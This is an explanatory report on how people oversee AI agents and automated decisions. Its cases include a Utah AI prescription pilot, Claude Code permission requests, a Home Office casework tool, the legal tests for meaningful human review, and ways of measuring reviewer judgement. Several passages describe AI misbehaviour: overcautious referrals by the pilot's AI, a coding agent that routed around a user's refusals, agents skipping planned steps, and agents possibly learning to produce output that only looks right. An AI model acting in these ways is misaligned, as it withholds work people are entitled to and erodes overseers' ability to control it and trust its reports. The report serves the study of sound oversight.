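The doctors' role is supposed to shrink over time. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes out. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal after it goes out, when the patient may already be taking the medicine. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors check only 10% of cases in the second phase, so the plan may have changed.

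The results of the first five months, scaled here to 1,000 requests, were as follows.

| The AI's decision | Requests | The reviewing doctor's view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 appropriate, 65 needed more information |
| Refer to a doctor | 280 | 193 appropriate, 87 overly cautious |

Fierce Healthcare also reports that in 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate. This figure makes the system look better than it should, because a second doctor reviewed a case only if the first had wanted more information. The second review could therefore only raise the rate of agreement. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctors approved, they would probably have questioned some of them.

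The doctors all worked with Doctronic, and the numbers are small. They come from no more than 250 patients, if the company kept to the agreement. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

A more basic limitation is that the doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so they wouldn't see a symptom it had failed to ask about. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This agreement is limited evidence that the decisions were right, because two doctors who read the same incomplete interview can both be wrong in the same way.

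The American College of Physicians (ACP) argues that prescription renewals are often more complex than they look, and that a doctor may notice a disease getting worse when a patient requests a refill. If the patient doesn't mention a change and the system doesn't ask about it, no trigger will fire.

The 87 overly cautious referrals also matter, since they are nearly a third of the doctors' referred cases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

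The state seems right about this, because a needless referral takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, while a missed one can harm a patient. A looser threshold would probably miss some of the 193 referrals that the doctors agreed with. Such tuning is also the kind of change that worries Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher quoted by TechTarget. She warns that once regulators have accepted a tool, its maker may be able to change it a good deal with less scrutiny than it had at the start.

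In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused on the grounds that a doctor was reviewing every decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That is a fair defence of the first phase, but it won't apply after that phase ends.

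The agreement sets that moment by number of patients, although it also requires the company to report how often doctors agree with the AI. Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000. There is a 78% chance that it makes no such mistake among the first 250 patients, and a 29% chance that it makes none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases. If the system then handled 1,000 renewals a month (an invented number) with the same error rate, doctors who read 5% to 10% of them would find such a mistake about once every 10 to 20 months.

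The evidence so far is reassuring but limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. In Doctronic's own analyses, cases where doctors and the AI disagreed posed minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, and the state did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

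Utah seems to have learned from the dispute in designing its newer pilots. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions for acne creams and gels, again with review that shrinks in stages. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. Two other companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, so the state can examine the errors first.

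### What the specialist should receive

A referral to the right person can still fail if it contains only a link and the words "please check". In the coffee machine case, a support employee blamed limescale for the leak. The reviewer can't judge whether limescale is the cause, so she asks a technician.

| Part of the handover | Coffee machine case (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | Can limescale make this model leak two weeks after delivery if the customer uses filtered water? |
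| Evidence | The customer's messages, the delivery record and the warranty. Nobody has checked whether she sent photographs by email. |
| Earlier views | The agent recommends refusal, and the reviewer leans towards a refund. The technician sees this after he has answered. |
| Deadline | Noon on 5 June. |
| Authority | He can stop the refusal, approve a refund or replacement, and pause other refusals that blame limescale. |
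| If he doesn't answer | A second technician gets the case. If she hasn't answered by the end of the day, the firm pays. |
| Feedback | The reviewer receives his answer and his reasons. |

If the reviewer asks a narrow question, the technician doesn't have to read the whole case, but he may miss that it's the wrong question. He should be able to open the full record and answer a different question if he thinks it matters more.

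*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, which is guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for companies that run agents, recommends that high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. It also recommends that each request describe the action, its likely impact, the agent's reasoning and the steps so far. This is a vendor's advice, with no results to support it.

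It also has the reviewer read the agent's reasoning before she decides, which risks the over-reliance seen in the fact-checking experiment. A specialist who reads "the agent and the reviewer both think it's limescale" may well be swayed just as easily, although that experiment didn't test referrals between colleagues.

Hiding the earlier views until the specialist has answered has little downside, because the tool can then show them and let him change his answer. If the tool keeps both answers, the firm can learn how often the earlier views change his decision. The tool should show facts that the reviewer has found, such as the support chat of 20 May, with the evidence from the start.

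AWS also recommends a time limit, after which the case goes to another reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. That default is hard to choose because refusing to act can also do harm. A patient who waits for a doctor, for example, may run out of blood pressure tablets. At the refund desk, paying after two missed deadlines can cost the firm £240, but doing nothing would leave the customer with a leaking machine and no answer. If the default is to refuse, the firm also has a reason to leave its specialists short of time.

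The specialist's authority matters most when the agent keeps working during the review. If the technician finds that limescale can't cause this leak, other customers may be about to receive the same wrong refusal, and he should be able to stop those refusals too. He may also send the case back, as the upper tiers in the system by Kim, Jeong and colleagues can. One named person should then be responsible for it, or the customer will wait while two people each assume the other is helping her.

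The technician's answer and reasons should also go back to the reviewer. Referrals are worth the specialist's time only if she knows which cases she would get wrong, and she can't learn that if she never hears how her referrals were resolved. Feedback can also mislead her. If managers tell her only about needless referrals, she will refer less and less. Even balanced feedback covers only the cases she referred, so specialists should also read a random sample of the ones she kept.

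## Why do reviewers approve without judging, and what helps?

Many people who oversee agents eventually stop weighing the evidence and simply approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they no longer pay close attention to what they are approving. A reviewer who has stopped weighing the evidence won't doubt a case, so she won't refer it to a specialist.

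Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is more than tiredness: overseeing agents gradually wears down the abilities that oversight needs, and agents trained on people's approvals may then learn to be easy to approve. There is decent evidence that these abilities decline, but the claim about what agents learn is still a conjecture.

### An irony from 1983

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more an automated system does, the less its operator practises the work and knows about what is going on. The operator still has to step in when the system fails, and those cases often call for the most skill.

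Suppose one reviewer at the refund desk handled refunds herself for years before the firm bought its agent. She knows that couriers sometimes record a parcel as delivered when they have left it at a depot. After two years of approving the agent's recommendations, she thinks of this less often, and a colleague who joined last month has never learned it.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents. Someone who used to make decisions and now approves them has fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider another explanation. She also loses track of what the agent is doing, because following it takes a lot of attention and rarely changes the outcome. Experts are at risk too, especially just outside their own field, such as when an experienced programmer supervises an agent writing in a language she doesn't know.

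People then fall back on shortcuts. Mitchell and her co-authors cite research on developers who assumed an agent would follow its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents often skip planned steps, so this shortcut is unreliable.

### What people approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and it still asks some users. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

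The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers approve without judging. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of them. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, someone has to know which requests they should have refused.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

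The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people probably take more care when they could lose their own data. But people also tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching. The drop during the session looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous request appeared at a random time. If the fastest clickers tended to see it later, the drop partly reflects differences between testers. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. Even so, these problems seem too small to explain a miss rate of 86%.

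Over longer periods, the cause is harder to identify. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on public software projects in 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% in the first half of their records and 36.8% in the second. Between their first and last reviews, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers probably weren't becoming more lenient in general.

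Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. I don't find this convincing, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less whether she has stopped looking or the faults have become rarer. All four main agents in the study were updated during the year, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. The typical time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time when nobody was looking at the code.

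The evidence of lost skill is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which raised the possibility that working with AI makes them less skilled without it. They also cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Observational studies can't easily rule out other causes, and writing an essay is a different task from reviewing an agent's work.

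One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns pages for users to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan they have to keep in their heads. Agents also change faster than people can learn their weaknesses. The Claude Code figures give the objection some support, because people who reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands seem to have learned where their attention is most useful (though some of the rejected plans may have been sound ones the user didn't want). But adapting this way means hardly reading the commands, and in the experiment about six in seven testers let a dangerous one through.

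### Could agents learn to be easy to approve?

Companies commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how rarely users object. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a tired reviewer could then approve a fluent, confident account without checking it. If the company counts her approval as a success, training could favour similar accounts without anyone intending it, and the next tired reviewer would find them even easier to approve.

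A simple model makes the incentive clear. Suppose that a reviewer properly checks a share $c$ of cases and approves those in which the result is right, which has probability $A$. In the other cases she approves whatever looks right, which has probability $F$. Then

$$P(\text{approve}) = c\,A + (1-c)\,F$$

Suppose the reviewer checks a share $c$ of cases. If the agent's results are right one percentage point more often, its approval rate rises by $c$ points. If they only look right one point more often, it rises by $1-c$ points. Improving accuracy therefore raises the approval rate four times as much as improving appearance when the reviewer checks 80% of cases, but only a quarter as much when she checks 20%. The developers would see the approval rate rise whether the results were right more often or only looked right more often.

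Some evidence supports parts of this loop. Mitchell and her co-authors cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. But they cite no case of an agent whose reports became easier to skim because its reviewers were tired, and they call the loop "potential".

A smaller version of this problem could occur even without training the model. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns about tools that use a person's past approvals to predict which permissions she would grant next. If she approved the last 30 requests because she was rushing to meet a deadline, such a tool would wrongly treat those approvals as evidence of trust.

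A firm can avoid both versions by not treating approval as proof of a good result. At the refund desk, the cases that reviewers read in full would be a much better training signal than the recommendations they approved.

### How the tool and the job encourage approval

Even an alert reviewer can't do much with an uninformative request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study, covers 290 reports about agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, the study describes a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how often approval goes wrong, because people don't report requests that caused no trouble.

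Approval usually takes one click, while disagreeing often takes an explanation. Let $q$ be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong, $k$ the extra minutes it takes to reject it, and $V$ the number of minutes she would give up to get the case right. Rejecting is worth her while only if $qV - k > (1-q)V$, or

$$q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2V}$$

In a hypothetical example, rejecting takes a reviewer four minutes longer than approving. If she would give up 20 minutes to get the case right, she rejects when she is more than 60% sure that the agent is wrong. If a quota makes her willing to give up only five, she rejects only when she is more than 90% sure. If she would give up only four, she never rejects. A quota can therefore increase approvals even if it doesn't require them.

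Some reviewers also lack the authority to act on their doubts. The Home Office has a tool for reviewing whether migrants on immigration bail must keep wearing GPS tags. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* complains that officials can only accept or reject the tool's recommendations, and that an automatic "harm score" determines how long someone wears a tag.

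People who supervise coding agents have less reason to refuse a request if they learn that refusing changes little. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent then found another way to continue. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

The best-documented dispute about unequal effort concerns another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies fixed rules to people's immigration records and recommends cases for officials to consider for a particular action. It has been in use since 2019 or 2020, according to Eastern Eye (2024). Its users face a choice similar to that of people who oversee agents, although IPIC isn't an agent itself.

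Privacy International, a campaign group, complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, in August 2025. One of its charges was that officials have to justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a redacted user guide that the ministry has since disclosed, largely bears this out:

| Choice | What the official has to do |
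|---|---|
| Accept | Select "accept", then "confirm". |
| Reject | Select "reject", tick at least one reason, then confirm. If no listed reason fits, explain why. |
| Place on hold | Select this option, tick a reason, then confirm. If no listed reason fits, explain why. |

The rejection form has a text box marked "optional", though the guide calls it "desirable" to fill it in whatever the reason. So the only justification required is often a ticked box. Officials are also supposed to check the person's record in the main casework system before choosing any of the three options. Accepting creates work too, because the official must then book the action in that system.

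So rejecting a recommendation does take more effort than accepting one, but the difference is smaller than the complaint implies. The risk of being questioned may matter more, because an official who rejects a recommendation leaves a reason that a manager could question, while one who accepts it doesn't. Privacy International also says, based on its own reading of the documents, that officials have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance.

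According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office answered that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the ministry encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation doesn't carry it out, because someone still has to enter the action in the casework system. The ministry added that IPIC doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted this account, but it was ruling on which documents the ministry could withhold under freedom of information law, not on whether officials review the recommendations properly.

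Having no targets for acceptances addresses only part of the criticism. Privacy International points to officials' general targets and backlogs, and pressure to finish cases is enough to make officials favour the quicker choice. The ministry also told the person who requested the documents that it checks a random sample every year, but that sample is of data and rules. It would have to sample officials' decisions to find out whether they are exercising judgement.

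The ministry does have a good reason to ask officials why they reject recommendations, because the answers can reveal a faulty rule. It could get the same information without favouring acceptance by also asking for a reason when they accept.

### Making the reviewer decide first

A "cognitive forcing function" is a feature that makes people think at the moment of decision. The simplest one has the reviewer record her own view before she sees the agent's. A tool can also hide the recommendation until she asks for it, or show her a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" In the coffee machine case, an honest answer would be that the 30 days run from the order, which is the weak point.

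Mitchell and colleagues rely on Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that forcing functions can reduce over-reliance on AI. They add that people may like such systems less. A firm that lets its reviewers choose the tool they prefer could therefore end up with one that makes them less accurate.

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues gives some indirect support, since people did badly on the AI's mistakes when they saw its label and explanation. But people who judged without a label were not shown one afterwards. A reviewer who records "pay the refund" and then reads a persuasive case for refusal may still change her mind, so the benefit could be smaller.

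Recording a view would also take time. At one minute for each of the 120 daily exceptions at the invented refund desk, it would use 2 of the reviewers' 26 hours a day. It can become a formality too, because a reviewer who knows that the agent usually recommends refusal can type "refuse" without reading anything. The firm might do better to require it only where a mistake would be serious.

### Equal effort for yes and no

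Reviewers can give a reason for approving or rejecting a case without writing a paragraph. A refund reviewer could tick the record that settled the case, such as the courier's record, the warranty or a support chat. Ticking can become automatic too, but the tool can check the log to detect when she ticks a record she hasn't opened.

It may be better to make dangerous commands harder to approve than to refuse. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents and their tools, describes a design that allows one-tap approval only for requests the software hasn't flagged. The user can refuse a request from a locked phone but can't approve one. The software also shows its own warning above the agent's description, since an agent can give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command. The drawback is that approving requests by phone takes longer.

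This works for commands because refusing one usually leaves things as they were. At a refund desk, refusing a refund can harm the customer as much as approving one harms the firm, so it makes more sense for both choices to take equal effort. This argument is based on incentives, not on an experiment showing that reviewers make fewer mistakes.

### Fewer and weightier requests

People reject plans far more often than commands, so it may help to ask them fewer but more important questions. One way is to let the agent work without asking permission inside a sandbox, an isolated space where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84%. It adds that a sandbox protects the user only if somebody has set it up correctly. Having people approve whole plans also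 reduces requests, but it doesn't catch later mistakes in individual steps.

Anthropic's auto mode has a program check each action instead of asking the user. In the experiment with paid testers, the program and the testers judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic's figures imply the following results:

| | Program blocked | Program allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

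The program blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. People who saw fewer requests might pay more attention to each, but the experiment didn't test that. It also included no safe commands, so it doesn't show how often the program blocks those.

This is good evidence for the view that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are part of the answer, but object that explanations can themselves anchor people and that no interface can make up for long shifts or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. For dangerous commands, the objection now seems much weaker to me, because the program works without the reviewer's attention.

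But the result doesn't apply to the coffee machine case. A refusal letter contains nothing that looks dangerous, and whether it is right depends on what the returns policy means and what the customer told support. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) also warns that users may have little or no control over an automatic reviewer.

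The requests that remain should make clear what approving them will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user can undo an action and asking for extra confirmation if she can't. The refund tool could replace "Approve recommendation?" with "Refuse £240 to a customer who reports a fault?", which would give the reviewer a reason to pause before approving.

### Breaks, rotation and practice

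Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, citing research that rest helps people stay vigilant and pointing to the legal limits on pilots' working hours as a model. The drop in refusals after 50 requests suggests that some people who supervise coding agents need a break well before the end of the day. It would be a mistake to copy that number for other kinds of review, because a refund reviewer handles about 30 exceptions a day and spends minutes on each, while a developer may answer a permission request in seconds. The experiment also didn't test whether a break restores people's attention.

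Rotation can mean moving people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Yu and colleagues also suggest limiting how many of an agent's pull requests any one person reviews. Their data give some support for this, because approvals rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date. But they haven't tested rotation, and one drawback is that a new reviewer has to learn the typical mistakes that someone who has reviewed the agent for months already knows.

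In unaided practice, reviewers regularly do the underlying work themselves, without the agent's help. This is meant to preserve the skill that Bainbridge worried about, and for newcomers it may be the only way to learn how to decide a refund. Reading a case in full takes 20 minutes at the invented firm, but practice need not add to the reading, because the firm already needs people to read a random sample of 20 settled cases a day. If the tool hides the agent's decision until the readers have made their own, the sample gives each of the four reviewers five practice cases a day. Hiding the decision also makes the sample a better measure of the agent's errors, because the readers can't anchor on its answer.

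### Who gains from an approval?

Practice won't help a reviewer who has a reason to approve whatever the agent produces. A developer who runs a coding agent is often both its user and its overseer, so every refusal delays her own work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the agent's output is approved, and removing targets that reward volume.

Moving the decision to another employee may not be enough. The Cigna doctors who reportedly signed denials in batches hadn't written the system's recommendations, but they worked for the company that saved the money. At the refund desk, a reviewer with a bonus for closed cases gains from approving any recommendation, and a manager with a tight refund budget gains from every refusal. Paying reviewers for each error they find would instead lead them to overturn correct recommendations. It would be fairer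 to judge reviewers by how often their decisions match those of someone who has read the whole case independently.

Separation also takes more time, since a second person has to learn what the first already knows. It makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse.

The remaining measures take staff time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the refund firm asks reviewers to record a view on every exception, gives each of them three ten-minute breaks and has them read the 20 sampled cases. That leaves 15 hours and 20 minutes of the original 26 hours, or less than 8 minutes for each exception. To get back to 13 minutes, the firm would have to hire two more reviewers or cut the number of exceptions from 120 to about 74 a day.

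## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers exercise real judgement?

Hiring more reviewers or cutting the number of exceptions gives each reviewer more time, but the firm still has to find out whether they use that time to judge cases. This can also matter legally, because a decision may count as automated even if a person clicked the button.

### What the law counts as review

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Regulators' guidelines require more than token human involvement, so a decision still falls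 under Article 22 if its reviewer approves every output. The guidelines set no minimum for how much a reviewer must read or how many errors they must catch.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to lenders, who then decided whom to accept. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation might count as the decision if reviewers almost always follow it. The court gave no figure for "strongly", and the ruling is less certain to apply inside a single firm because SCHUFA's scores passed between two companies. A review tool should at least record what the reviewer considered besides the recommendation.

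In August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber nearly €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts with a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. Uber plans to appeal, and told Reuters (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The two sides disagree about whether a person took part at all, so the case doesn't settle when human review is more than a token step. A good log of each decision ought to settle whether a person took part.

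Britain replaced its own version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations there may now automate most significant decisions if they apply safeguards, such as letting people contest the result, with tighter limits where sensitive data is involved. A decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which is draft guidance, explains the phrase with five criteria. The reviewer should:

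- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take the relevant data into account.

She has to meet these criteria for every decision, before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how she was involved. Spot checks aren't enough. By this test, the 880 refund requests that the invented firm's agent settles each day are automated decisions, however good the random sample. So are most of the refusals if a reviewer reads 30 of 200 late requests and then refuses all 200. (It is debatable whether refusing a £240 refund is significant enough for the rules to apply. Refusing a benefit or a visa plainly is.)

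The draft treats a system differently if it only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A system that refuses every request arriving more than 30 days after delivery might qualify, but one that refuses requests in which the agent found no mention of a fault probably wouldn't, because the agent has to interpret the messages.

The regulator had planned to finish the guidance in summer 2026, and a statutory code isn't expected before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In October it also asked organisations for evidence on AI agents, with a deadline of 20 November, as Heaton (2026) relates in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*

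An employer can easily misjudge its own hiring process. Most of the employers the ICO examined in its work on recruitment believed that their software only supported decisions. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager reads the "green" applications but glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. Only the green candidates get a real review, although the same manager handles both groups. A refund firm should therefore measure review separately for recommendations to pay and to refuse, because an average could hide the same pattern.

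Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk AI systems must build them so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop them (Article 14, as amended and reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*). Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary refund desk isn't on the high-risk list.

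Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a tool to have a working stop button and a way to overturn a result. The maker only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. A notice on the screen might satisfy that, though people can know about a bias and still not resist it. The act also sets no minimum rate for detecting errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. For example, an inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button works, but not that an overseer would press it at the right time.

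Article 14 is stricter for certain systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces. At least two competent people must separately verify the identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work. The article doesn't require the first person's answer to be hidden from the second.

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations define which actions a person must approve before an agent takes them, such as irreversible ones, and check that this oversight remains effective. A review tool therefore needs approval points that the agent can't skip. The framework leaves each organisation to decide what counts as effective.

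Formal authority to override an algorithm doesn't guarantee that reviewers can exercise real judgement. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes how Poland's job centres used an algorithm to categorise unemployed people from 2014 to 2019. Advisers could formally override it, but heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines often prevented them from intervening effectively. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, suggests asking whether the reviewer has information that the algorithm lacks, or a way to get it. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. A reviewer with only the algorithm's data would probably confirm the flag.

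### Why the override rate misleads

None of these rules supplies a number, so firms tend to use one they already have, the override rate. This is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. It depends on the agent as well as the reviewer. If the agent is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, the override rate is

$$O = eD + (1-e)F$$

Here $D$ is the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects. $F$ is the false rejection rate, the share of right recommendations that she rejects. Four invented teams, each with 1,000 exceptions, show how little $O$ reveals about the other two:

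| Team | Agent wrong | Errors caught | Right results rejected | Override rate | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, careful reviewers | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Poor agent, idle reviewers | 100 | 15 | 5 | 2% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Poor agent, careful reviewers | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 90% | 1.1% |
| Poor agent, reviewers who reject every tenth case unread | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

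A manager who demanded more overrides from the idle team could easily end up with the last one.

In that last team, the detection rate equals the false rejection rate because the decisions have nothing to do with whether the agent is right. The same is true of someone who approves everything, whose rates are both zero. A firm should therefore expect people who are judging cases to have, at minimum, a detection rate clearly above their false rejection rate. This test is undemanding, since even the idle team passes it, but it does identify reviewers who contribute nothing.

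An organisation can still use the override rate to decide when to look more closely. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the Dutch regulator, in its draft, treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation. If one reviewer's rate falls from 10% to 2% within a month of a software update, somebody should read a few of her cases to see whether the agent improved or she stopped checking its work.

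A reviewer who refers every case to a specialist never accepts a wrong result, so the firm needs to count referrals separately. It also has to decide what counts as catching an error. If the agent refused a customer's request because it misread the delivery date, and the reviewer overturns the refusal because she feels sorry for the customer, she has reached the right result without finding the error.

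### When the reviewer and the agent disagree

Detection and false rejection rates don't show whether the agent changed the reviewer's mind. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure that by recording a person's decision before and after they see the AI's advice. They look only at cases where the person and the AI began with different answers and one of them was right.

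Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the AI's advice could have helped:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where she was wrong, the AI was right and she switched}}{\text{cases where she was wrong and the AI was right}}$$

Relative self-reliance covers the cases where it could have done harm:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where she was right, the AI was wrong and she kept her answer}}{\text{cases where she was right and the AI was wrong}}$$

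Someone who relies on the AI perfectly scores 100% on both, while someone who always gives in scores 100% and 0%.

Suppose a refund reviewer decides 100 exceptions in this way, with these invented results:

| First answers | Cases | Right after she saw the agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 73 | 73 |
| Reviewer wrong, agent right | 15 | 12 |
| Reviewer right, agent wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 0 |

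The reviewer was right in 81 of 100 cases by herself and 87 with the agent's help, so the tool appears to work, but the agent alone would have been right in 88. She had the right answer by herself in eight of the 12 cases the agent got wrong, and she gave it up in six of them. Her relative self-reliance, the share of those eight cases in which she kept her right answer, is therefore only 25%.

The firm needs to know that, and an ordinary accuracy figure would not have shown it. But the measure has drawbacks. It took 100 cases to produce eight that bear on self-reliance, and somebody had to establish the right answer in each. Recording a view first may also make the reviewer more careful than usual, so a firm that uses this procedure only during tests may overestimate how well its reviewers normally judge cases.

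### Planting mistakes in the queue

A seeded error is a known mistake placed in the review queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. Seeding lets an organisation test reviewers on wrong recommendations whenever it wants, even though real ones may be rare and nobody knows in advance which they are. According to PPC Land, the Dutch regulator's draft includes a similar idea called "mystery shopping", which uses test cases where the system's output is deliberately misleading.

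At the refund desk, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Take a closed exception for which two people have agreed on the right answer, and change the customer's name and order number.
2. Make one mistake in the agent's work, such as counting the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery. Then update every later step to match, because a real error would also have carried through to the conclusion.
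3. Put the case into the queue at a random time, mixed with closed cases whose recommendations are right. The second group measures false rejections.
4. Block the result, so that no letter or payment goes out.
5. Tell the reviewer the same day what she caught or missed.

If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors in a month, her observed detection rate is 70%, but 20 errors are too few to estimate her true rate precisely. The exact 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If her true rate were 46%, she would catch 14 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 88%, she would catch 14 or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. She might therefore be missing more than half of the errors or about one in eight.

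Her score would also vary from month to month even if her ability stayed the same. With a true rate of 70%, she would catch 10 or fewer out of 20 about one month in 21, and 18 or more about one month in 28. Four equally good reviewers get 48 monthly scores a year. By luck alone, about two of those scores would be 50% or lower and about two would be 90% or higher. A manager who praised one reviewer and warned another because of these scores would be responding to chance, not to a difference in ability.

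Pooling the team's scores gives a more precise estimate. After three months, the team has faced 240 seeded errors, and a score of 70% would have an interval from about 64% to 76%. That is precise enough to show that the team misses many errors, but less useful for detecting change. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 70% to 60%, the firm would need about 356 seeded errors before the fall and another 356 after it. At 80 a month, collecting both sets would take about nine months.

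Each reviewer would see about one seeded error a day. At 13 minutes each, the four seeded errors would take 52 minutes of the team's time, and the matching correct cases would add to that. Reviewers who know about the seeding may check every case more carefully. That helps while the seeding continues, but the measured rate won't be a good measure of how they work after it stops.

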